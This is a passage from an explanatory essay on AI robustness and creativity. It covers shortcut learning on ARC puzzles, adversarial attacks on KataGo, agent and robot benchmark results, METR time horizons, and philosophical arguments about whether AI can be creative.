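A system can also solve the small puzzle with the bars by keeping the bar with the lower number, because that bar remains in both examples (2 rather than 5, and 3 rather than 7). This rule gives the right answer on the test but erases the wrong bar in 1 1 0 6 6 6, so we can't tell from a correct test answer which rule a system found.

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studies this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format. Each puzzle is based on one of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues had people and models, including o3, solve each puzzle and write down its rule. When the models received the puzzles as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy. But their rules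 captured the intended concept much less often than people's did, and more often relied on superficial features.

The models' accuracy fell sharply when they were given pictures instead of text, yet they often described the right rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone can therefore make a model look better or worse at abstraction than it is. The written rules are imperfect evidence too, because a model may describe a rule other than the one it used. The models also date from 2025, before most of the progress on ARC-AGI-2.

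A solver who uses a different rule from the puzzle's author may still be right. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post, discusses puzzles for which only two to five of nine people found the intended solution. It tentatively suggests that some of these puzzles have several equally valid answers. If so, both people and models lose points for giving a valid answer other than the intended one.

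Shortcuts are probably less likely to work in ARC-AGI-3, because a rule that happens to work on one level is likely to fail when a later level combines it with others. Astra's notes support this. In one game, it recorded the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which gives the lengths that the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10 should have. Here Astra treats the game as a set of moving parts, much as a person might. Nobody has yet systematically compared such notes with what human players thought the rules were.

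### One move from the solution

In the 15-puzzle, the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a tray with one empty space until they are in order. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) uses the puzzle to show how a model can master a task and still fail at its easiest cases.

One researcher generated a million randomly scrambled boards and had a conventional algorithm solve each one. He then trained a small language model only to continue these solutions, so that predicting the next token meant choosing the next move. On 3,000 new boards, the model played exactly the algorithm's moves 2,996 times and found a different solution twice. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorised the answers.

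Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Random scrambling almost never produces an easy board. Only about one board in three million is 20 moves or fewer from the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none. Nearly solved boards did appear in training, because every solution passes through one just before the end, but almost never as starting positions. The model's skill seems to depend on where in the sequence a position appears, even though this makes no difference to the puzzle.

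A person usually learns the easy boards first, and anyone who can solve the hard ones can solve the easy ones too. We can't assume the same of a model that learned by imitation. The fix is probably simple here, since Bhatia could add easy boards to the training data, but it only works if someone has thought of the missing cases in advance. The model was also tiny and could learn about the puzzle only from finished solutions, so the demonstration doesn't show that Astra would fail in the same way.

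### Losing to a weak player at Go

The Go program KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself, not by imitating people, and became much stronger than the best professionals. But its training covered only the kinds of position that arise in those games.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it is bad at Go in general, and amateurs can beat it.

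The best-known trick against the Go program KataGo exploits the rule for capturing stones. A player captures a group by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group, then gradually surrounds it. KataGo treats the group as safe until it is too late to save it. Strong players seldom build such rings, so KataGo had little chance to learn to judge them. People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, learned it and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

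KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others. Each gave some protection against the known attacks, so the researchers trained new attackers against the improved programs:

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions | 91% |
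| Several rounds of attacks and retraining | 81% |
| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% |

Most of the new attacks that worked were variations on the ring. The defended programs had learned to counter particular examples but not the general idea, which people can understand after a short explanation. None of the defences tested by 2024 could withstand a newly trained attacker.

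KataGo also can't learn from a defeat until its developers retrain it. Its network stays the same between games, so an opponent who finds a winning trick can keep using it. A human professional who had lost three games to a ring would watch for one in the next game.

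## How reliable are AI agents and robots when conditions vary?

AI agents and robots are still fairly unreliable when conditions vary. In a test of ten models, published in October 2026, agents lost more than a fifth of their score when testers put a flaw in their instructions, records or tools. Robots controlled by four leading models also did worse when the lighting, the camera or the wording of a request changed. The losses differ greatly between models. Most of these tests don't include people for comparison.

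### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent organises a conference in 100 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the result, it succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

An agent that notices its mistakes can do much better. If e is the chance of a mistake at each step, r the share of mistakes that the agent repairs, and n the number of steps, then

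success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

With a 1% error rate per step (e) and 100 steps (n), repairing half of the mistakes raises the success rate from 37% to 61%. Repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%, the same as making a tenth as many mistakes. But some mistakes can't be repaired, such as sending 300 people an invitation with the wrong date.

Real mistakes aren't independent either. An agent that misreads the date at the start may get twenty later steps wrong as a result. If mistakes cluster, more runs have none, so the formula can underestimate the success rate.

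Most tests report how often an agent succeeds on one attempt, but consistency means succeeding on all k attempts at the same task. If pᵢ is the chance of success on task i, the one-attempt score is the average of pᵢ across tasks, and the score for succeeding on all k attempts is the average of pᵢ^k.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports a GPT-5 agent's results on software tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solves the mixed tasks half of the time, it would average 50% with one attempt per task. With six attempts per task, it would succeed every time on about 34% of the tasks, while an agent with a 50% chance on every task would do so on fewer than 2%.

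GPT-5 was therefore more predictable than its average suggests, but trying again would rarely have helped with the third of tasks that it failed on every run. METR normally runs each task only six times, so matching results don't prove that an agent would always pass or always fail. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass all six runs about 53% of the time.

### Time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

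A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR hires start without knowing the project, like a new freelancer, and would probably be faster if they knew it, so an agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an experienced employee for two hours. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, so the horizon doesn't show how often people fail.

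On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. We can compare this with an agent that has a constant failure rate, meaning the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task. Its chance of success halves every 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon is

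289 × ln(1/0.8) / ln 2 ≈ 93 minutes

The actual figure is less than a third of that. The table compares the constant failure rate with a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the model's two published horizons:

| Length of task for a person | Constant failure rate | Curve through both horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
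| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and better on very long ones, so length is only part of what makes a task hard for it. A likely explanation is that some short tasks contain an obstacle the model can't get past, while some long ones consist of work it does well. GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others, which fits this explanation.

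The evidence for the mismatch is not conclusive, because the 50% horizon is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. At the lower end, a constant failure rate would predict an 80% horizon of about 35 minutes, which isn't far from 27 minutes.

Many jobs need more than 80% reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

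METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, which means a lower e and a higher r in the formula above.

### When the tasks run out

These tasks no longer measure the newest models well. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR often has to estimate how long those would take a person.

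In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. On one of these, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of their designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

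The original tasks have clear instructions, and a program can check the result. Ordinary work is messier. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when a person judges the whole result. OpenAI's figures for its own research staff suggest how large the difference may be. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

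The success rate also depended on the type of work. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored model training, but in only 25% when they wrote code for running models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have started giving the agents different tasks as the models improved, so the trend may not be due only to better models.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. The comparison is rough, because employees choose which tasks to give the agents, but other evidence also suggests that agents do worse on real work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026)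 gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

### Flawed instructions and tools

An agent that handles refunds for a shop may receive an outdated policy, a customer's message without the order number, or a wrong description of the payment software. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) introduced such flaws one at a time into the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work, or the description of the tools. In each, they removed something important, added something irrelevant, or replaced something correct with something false.

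The researchers took 25 tasks from each of two existing tests and made 12 altered versions of each task. APEX-Agents covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and Toolathlon covers work with various software applications. Ten models attempted every original task and every altered version with the same harness. A second language model checked that each altered task still had a solution. If an altered task left out essential information, the agent could get it by asking a simulated user.

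The table shows the scores and relative drops for six of the models, along with the average of all ten.

| Model | APEX-Agents, original → altered | Drop | Toolathlon, original → altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 6% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 16% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 3% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 25% |
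| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 47% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 24% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 27% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 56% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 26.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored highest on the original APEX-Agents tasks but below most of the other models on the altered ones, so someone who chose an agent by its original score would have picked one of the most fragile. Kimi K3's score barely fell on the altered tasks, but Claude Opus 5 did far better on them than Kimi K3 did on the original ones.

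The models attempted each version of a task only once, so the individual figures are unreliable. GLM-5.2, for example, originally solved four of 25 Toolathlon tasks (16%). It might have solved three or six on a second run, which would have changed its relative drop a lot. Some of the failures on altered tasks must also be due to chance. But all ten models did worse on both tests, which would be very unlikely if the flaws made no difference.

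Subtle flaws can do more harm than obvious ones. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered the success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by only 5. According to one false description, a program could open only certain types of file. The program still worked, so the agent got no error message that would have revealed the mistake. These figures come from only 19 altered tasks of each kind.

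### Do agents notice?

An agent must notice that something is wrong before it can recover. Xu, Han and colleagues read the records of all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the original task but failed an altered one. In 27 of them, the model never expressed doubt about a value or a conclusion. In two others it expressed a passing doubt, and in the last it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. The most common mistake, in 13 cases, was accepting a false value and using it in the rest of the work.

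This is worrying for anyone who hopes that an agent will ask for help when it needs to. But the researchers examined only failures, and an agent that notices a false value and corrects it will usually succeed, so the 30 cases can't show how often the model notices a flaw. They also come from a single model, the one whose score fell most on APEX-Agents. In addition, a model may detect a problem without writing about it.

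### Does greater ability bring robustness?

*AgentPerturb* found some evidence that better models are more robust. The three models that scored highest on a general ability index, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, lost less than half as much performance on average as the other seven. But across all ten models, the correlation between ability and robustness was weak and could be due to chance. DeepSeek's two models are one point apart on the index, yet one lost 4% on APEX-Agents and the other lost 47%.

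Wang, Chen and colleagues reported in *AgentNoiseBench* (February 2026) that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. They tested 24 models, nearly all from 2025 or earlier, on conversations with simulated users and on questions that require a search. Adding noise, such as contradictory requests, failing tools and misleading search results, reduced accuracy by an average of 20.8%. Each model attempted every task four times, so individual results are less affected by chance than those in *AgentPerturb*. However, the noise was harder to handle than everyday noise because the researchers had refined it to disrupt a strong model as much as possible.

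Models with reasoning switched on were reportedly less robust in most situations. The proposed explanation is that a reasoning model can treat noise as an important clue and build a careful argument around it. This may also be why typing errors reduced GPT-5.4's performance more with reasoning on.

Their own figures for models tested in both modes are less clear. The table shows the relative drop in accuracy when tools returned faulty results:

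| Model | Conversations, reasoning off | Conversations, reasoning on | Search, reasoning off | Search, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 22% | 15% | 17% |
| GLM-4.6 | 35% | 25% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-Max | 40% | 36% | 23% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 47% | 29% | 19% |

Reasoning made three of these models more robust in conversations and less robust in searches, and had the opposite effect on Gemini. Some of the differences are small enough to come from rounding. Whether reasoning helps probably depends on the task, so the conclusion that it makes agents less robust is too strong.

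*AgentNoiseBench* compares models with and without reasoning, while *AgentPerturb* compares models of different general ability. Together they suggest that more capable agents are somewhat more robust on average, but that we can't predict how robust a particular agent will be. On simple text tasks, consistency follows accuracy much more closely. An agent faces more kinds of disturbance, and one mistake can affect every later step.

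### Robots in changed surroundings

General-purpose models can now control robots directly. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tasks. The model receives camera images, chooses where the robot's arm should move, and gets the result before making its next choice. Software converts each choice into joint movements.

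To measure robustness, the researchers started with tasks such as picking up the billiard ball of a certain colour and changed one condition at a time. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, include credit for partly completed tasks:

| Condition | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Background and lighting | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
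| Camera position | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Image quality | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Wording of the request | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Robot's starting pose | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Poor images, with noise, a partly covered lens or missing frames, caused the largest drop, with GPT-6.1 Sol losing about four fifths of its score. Its average over the five changed conditions is 0.70, which doesn't show how badly it does with a faulty camera. The best vision systems can name objects in noisy photographs as well as people can, but a robot also has to work out exactly where the object is.

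Rewording a request without changing its meaning also lowered every model's score, by 0.09 to 0.18. The smaller differences are less certain because each model attempted each case only once. Gemini also ran with less reasoning than the others because its responses were too slow at the higher setting.

The models were much worse at handling objects than at understanding requests. On tasks such as pouring, scooping and holding a pot, they scored between 0.39 and 0.47, compared with 0.63 to 0.66 for the leading systems trained specifically for robots. All four models scored zero at stacking bowls, mostly because they repeatedly failed to grip the rim and ran out of steps.

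Further experiments with Astra show how much recovery matters. The robot was tested on four versions of a task that required putting a block in a box. It succeeded on all four when it had a record of its earlier actions, but on only two without one. In both failures, it picked up the block but then kept repeating the same unsuccessful attempts to put it down. The sample is tiny, but we would expect this kind of failure from an agent that can't remember what it has already tried.

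Huang and colleagues also connected Astra to a real robot, which picked up cups, stacked blocks and, once it had a depth sensor, folded a towel. It couldn't finish a more complicated sequence of folds on a garment. The paper doesn't report success rates for these trials, so the robustness scores apply only to simulation. Astra was also slow. Even in simulation, the simple pick-up tasks took an average of 32.5 minutes each, though a person could do most of them in seconds.

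### Driverless cars and human drivers

*AgentPerturb*, *AgentNoiseBench* and RoboColiseum compare AI systems only with each other. METR timed people, and Hong used a standard for human employees, but neither measured how people cope when someone tampers with their instructions. A new employee given an outdated refund policy might well approve the wrong refund too.

Driverless cars allow a more direct comparison, because human drivers use the same roads. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends time horizons to self-driving, though with less detailed data than for software. The constant failure rate model is also more natural for driving, since each mile brings a small chance of an accident.

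Human drivers set a high standard. The United States officially recorded about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023, including those caused by drunk and reckless drivers. If a fleet of driverless cars covers N miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is below about 3/N. The fleet would therefore need to cover roughly 240 million miles without a death to show that it is safer than the human average. Injuries are more common, so researchers can compare those sooner. A fair comparison also has to use similar roads and weather, because a company can keep its cars off difficult roads and out of bad weather.

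A driverless car that performs well on average can still respond badly to a rare event. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but also hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. An attentive human driver would probably have stopped and checked where she was before moving again. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month.

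## When would creativity or robustness count as genuine?

Some AI systems are already genuinely creative if creativity only requires making something new and valuable. If it also requires a particular way of thinking, the evidence is mixed and comes mostly from older models. If it requires someone who cares about the result, current systems probably don't qualify. Some people count a system as genuinely robust if it succeeds in enough different conditions, while others also require it to succeed for the right reasons.

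### Is the product enough?

The simplest argument considers only what a system makes:

1. Anything new and valuable is creative, however it came about.
2. AI systems have made some things that are new and valuable.
3. Therefore, some of what AI systems make is creative.

The unit-distance proof makes the second premise hard to deny, so the dispute is over the first. Gaut objects that an oyster can make a beautiful new pearl, a tree can grow an elegant canopy, and movements of the Earth's crust can form diamonds, yet none of these is creative. The first premise would also count lucky accidents as creative, such as the spilled paints in Gaut's example.

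In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, the philosopher Lindsay Brainard considers a narrower definition, which requires the product to add to someone's knowledge or understanding. This excludes pearls, but it includes a student who has just learned from a textbook how chemical bonds form. Her understanding is new to her and worth having, but she didn't reach it creatively. We could exclude the student by requiring an idea that nobody has had before, but then we would also exclude Boden's girl who thought of Shakespeare's image for sleep.

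A defender of the first premise can accept the odd cases. Brainard notes that Currie and Turner do something like this when they argue that evolution can be creative. That isn't absurd, since evolution produced eyes and wings without a plan. But then we learn nothing about something's maker by calling it creative. An engineer choosing between two bridge designs may not mind, because a good new design is equally useful wherever it came from. Brainard, however, finds the question of AI creativity relatively uninteresting on this reading, because the answer is so clearly yes.

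### Does creativity take a certain way of thinking?

People who care how a thing came about can argue as follows:

1. Something is creative only if it came about through the right kind of process, such as exploration or insight.
2. AI systems don't go through such a process.
3. Therefore, what they make isn't creative.

Brainard supports the first premise with the example of two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a plan from a library book step by step, while the other starts with a vague idea, tries things out and changes them as she goes. Only the second carpenter is creative. Gaut explains such cases with the principle that a creative person can't know in advance both exactly what the result will be and exactly how to achieve it. In *What is Creativity?*, Brainard therefore describes creativity as a kind of successful exploration.

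The second premise is less certain. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner requires only that a creative act be neither a copy nor the product of a fixed routine, and Brainard finds it plausible that even GPT-4 met this condition. Franceschelli and Musolesi, who applied Boden's criteria to language models, doubted that writing one token at a time allows transformational creativity. But we can't infer which processes produce a text from the fact that it is written one token at a time.

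Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, tests the argument on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. She uses the standards that psychologists apply to animals. In one experiment, food hangs from a perch on a long string. Some ravens solve the problem on their first try by pulling up a length of string, stepping on it and pulling again. Researchers who call this insight suppose that the raven worked through the steps in its head and understood something general about the world, such as how string behaves.

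AlphaGo does something like the first of these. Before each move, it simulates many ways the game could continue. One neural network suggests promising moves and another estimates the chance of winning from a given position. AlphaGo also favours moves it has rarely tried, so the search can go beyond what worked in training. It then plays the move it tried most often in these simulations.

AlphaGo's knowledge covers only standard Go. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corners gets extra points. A human player can usually adapt to a rule like this after a short explanation, but AlphaGo can't.

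Halina still credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity, because it changed how experts think about the game. According to a Go proverb, the second line from the edge is the route to defeat, but AlphaGo introduced a sequence of repeated moves there, now called the "giant crawl". Halina suggests that such proverbs help people learn but may also stop them from seeing good moves. If she is right, a system can be creative without the kind of insight she looks for in animals, and may even benefit from lacking human habits.

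Someone who accepts the first premise could reply that AlphaGo only explored a game with fixed rules, and that the people who studied its moves transformed the game's conceptual space. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what the space is. Boden defines a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that is familiar to a social group. By that definition, the space consists of the players' ideas about good play, which AlphaGo's games clearly changed. Whether AlphaGo or the people who studied its moves should get the credit is a separate question.

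### Evidence about the process

It is hard to tell from one success what process produced it. A crow named Betty became famous in 2002 for bending a straight wire into a hook and using it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. This looked like insight, but Halina points out that Betty sometimes bent a tool and then tried to use the wrong end, and that researchers later found that wild crows of her species naturally make hooked tools.

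*AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with Chinese participants on several steps that psychologists consider part of creative thinking. When listing words related to a cue, people moved further from the cue than any of the models did. People were also much better at choosing the most creative explanation of a picture puzzle from four options. In one puzzle, a man with a W on his shirt points a stick at a man with an E, and the answer is "white" (W hit E). GPT-4o chose correctly about 31 percentage points less often than people did.

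The researchers conclude that the models' high scores on creative tasks probably come from non-creative mechanisms, but their detailed results are less clear. In a task where each word had to follow from the previous one, GPT-4o's word chains moved about as far from their earlier words as people's did. GPT-4o was also the only model significantly worse than people at picking the most creative of 12 ideas. People who gave more weight to novelty when judging ideas tended to give less to appropriateness. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, showed the same pattern, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o didn't, so this resemblance to people isn't a sign of a more capable model.

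The results on the picture puzzles are especially hard to interpret. When people and models had to produce the answers themselves, GPT-4o beat people by about 39 points. It is unclear how it solved so many if it couldn't see a problem in a new way. It may have learned some puzzles in training, and people may have struggled to come up with English answers. The study is good evidence that these models behaved differently from people, but their process could still be creative.

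Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, compared 81 psychology students with 81 separate chats with ChatGPT-4o from March 2025. They built networks that link words people tend to produce together, such as "lion" and "tiger". Among people, shorter paths between words are associated with more original ideas. The researchers split the students into a more original half and a less original half by their scores on the Alternative Uses Test.

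| Group | Average steps between two words | Originality, all ideas | Originality, three best ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 4.38 | 1.99 | 2.25 |
| Less original students | 3.43 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| More original students | 3.33 | 2.11 | 2.59 |

ChatGPT had the longest paths but was slightly more original than the lower half of the students, so the human pattern didn't hold for it, which is a reason not to judge a model's originality by its word network. The result doesn't show that ChatGPT was unusually original, because the average for all students was about 2.04. ChatGPT also gave an average of 44 ideas, compared with 12 for the less original students, so it had more chances to produce three good ones. Because each network combines the answers of a whole group, ChatGPT's long paths don't directly reveal how the model stores concepts.

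A more direct method is to compare activity inside models with activity in the brain. Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, using brain scans of 170 people who were thinking of creative uses for objects. For every pair of objects, such as a kite and a brick, they calculated how much a person's brain activity differed. They did the same for the activity inside a language model, then checked whether the pairs that differed more in the brain also differed more in the model.

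Across 24 open models, the match with the default mode network, a set of brain regions involved in creative thinking, was closer for larger models (correlation 0.55) and for models with more original ideas (0.52). But the relationship was clearest when a model had only read the question, and it weakened once the model had written an answer. The study is therefore better evidence about how models represent an object, such as a kite, than about how they think of new uses for it.

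In most comparisons, the match was about as close when people and models only described the objects' properties. The link with originality also depends partly on the smallest model, and the correlation falls to 0.40 without that model. Ismayilzada and colleagues stress that their findings are correlational. To show that an internal pattern contributes to creativity, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the model's ideas get worse. They would also have to test newer systems, because none of these three studies includes the models that produced the mathematical results of 2026.

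### Does someone have to mean it?

Even a perfect match with human thinking might not satisfy philosophers who believe that creativity needs an agent. Brainard's argument about responsibility is roughly this:

1. A creative achievement must belong to someone who is responsible for it.
2. That kind of responsibility requires having ends of one's own, or being able to appreciate the result.
3. Current language models have no ends of their own and can't appreciate what they make.
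4. Therefore, they aren't creative.

Creativity requires more than a result that isn't accidental. Brainard's houseplants don't grow towards the window by accident, but they don't do so intentionally either. Intention isn't enough on its own, because you can deliberately stretch a stiff arm in a way you have never moved it before without being creative. Brainard therefore turns to Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes, who argue that calling someone creative is a form of praise, and that we shouldn't praise those who aren't responsible for what they did.

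Brainard asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese and got a funny one. If a friend had written it, we could learn something about the friend's sense of humour and perhaps their love of cheese, but Brainard thinks it would be a mistake to draw such conclusions about ChatGPT. She also cites the philosopher Susan Wolf's example of El Greco, who painted strangely elongated figures. Wolf thinks we should judge him differently if an eye condition kept him from seeing them as we do. ChatGPT is in a similar position because it can't taste or enjoy cheese.

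Brainard adds that creativity requires curiosity, by which she means a motivation to seek things such as knowledge and understanding. She argues that current models lack this motivation. Runco's term "artificial creativity" reflects a related view.

A good objection is that people can be creative without caring about their subject. A copywriter who hates cheese can write a brilliant slogan for it when her boss tells her to. She didn't choose the goal, and the slogan doesn't express her tastes. Brainard could reply that the slogan still reflects her commitment to writing well, and that she can see why it is funny. But then the argument depends on whether a model can appreciate anything, which is much harder to test than whether it can write a good slogan.

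Part of Brainard's case is also out of date. In 2023 she doubted that GPT-4 acted intentionally, partly because it had nothing like a scratchpad for working through and criticising its ideas. Reasoning models now have something similar, and OpenAI's model chose its own approach to Erdős's problem. These changes weaken her point about reflection more than her point about responsibility, since a model can revise a proof without caring whether it is true.

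Other philosophers have a less demanding standard for agency. Pearson and colleagues, for example, don't require conscious intention. Gaut requires "flair" as well as originality and value. Flair roughly means that the maker succeeds through skill and judgement rather than luck or mechanical search. He denies that AI can have flair, but *Can AI Create with flair?* argues that it can.

### Right answers for the right reasons

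Many people would deny that a model is robust if it detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest tubes, even if it scores well:

1. A system is genuinely robust only if it relies on something that determines the right answer.
2. A system that uses a shortcut relies on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer.
3. Therefore, such a system isn't genuinely robust, however well it scores.

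Knowing why a system succeeds gives us a better chance of predicting where it will fail. The opposing view is that robustness just means success across a wide enough range of conditions. A broader test would expose the tube detector without anyone looking inside the model. But a test covers only the conditions someone has thought of. KataGo looked superhuman until researchers trained an attacker that found the ring trick.

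The psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes a system's performance, or how it does on a test, from its competence, or what it can do. The tube detector's score exaggerates its competence. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness probably understates its competence, because it did much better when it could keep its reasoning. AlphaGo's developers ran into exaggerated performance during training. When they took many positions from the same game, the network memorised who had won and did badly on new games. They solved this by taking each of 30 million positions from a different game.

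Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against treating the human way of solving a task as the only real one. A calculator multiplies differently from a child working on paper, but nobody would say that it can't really multiply, so the "right reasons" don't have to be human reasons.

Suppose Ana has memorised a trick for telling whether a number is divisible by 9. She adds up the digits and checks whether the sum is divisible by 9. The digits of 4,752 add up to 18, so she says yes. She doesn't know why this works. Ben has noticed that the multiples of 9 on his practice sheets are always in the left-hand column.

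Both get full marks on the practice sheets. When the teacher shuffles the questions, Ben has to guess, but Ana is still right every time. She may even be more reliable than a classmate who understands division but makes careless mistakes. Her trick fails only under much stranger conditions, such as when numbers are written in base 12. Eighteen is then 16 (one twelve and six), and because those digits add up to 7, Ana would wrongly say that eighteen isn't divisible by 9.

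Ana's trick is very different from Ben's, even if someone who thinks competence requires understanding would say that she doesn't really know about divisibility. In base 10, the digit sum does determine the answer, because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9. We can therefore prove that her trick works for every whole number, which no finite set of test questions could establish. Knowing how a system gets its answers can thus be excellent evidence of robustness, even if robustness means only success. We rarely have anything close to such a proof for a large neural network.

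### What evidence could settle

We can separate questions of fact from questions about what words mean by imagining that both sides had a complete record of what a system did and what it learned from. Such a record would show whether Claude had already seen the Copenhagen group's work and whether a medical model relies on chest tubes. It might also show whether a language model considers and rejects alternatives as a person would.

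Other disagreements would remain. Two mathematicians could agree on every step that led to the unit-distance proof and still disagree about whether its maker had to care about geometry to be creative. More tests wouldn't settle whether Ana's trick counts as genuine competence, because we already know exactly where it works.

If curiosity means a tendency to seek information without being told to, researchers could test for it by giving an agent free time and seeing whether it investigates anything. If it means a felt interest, the agent's behaviour alone wouldn't settle whether the agent has it.

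How we define creativity can have practical consequences. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won the fine art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. According to Domanti and colleagues, US officials refused him copyright because they couldn't separate his contribution from the program's. Unlike the fair's judges, who could choose a winner by looking at the picture, the officials had to ask who had made it.
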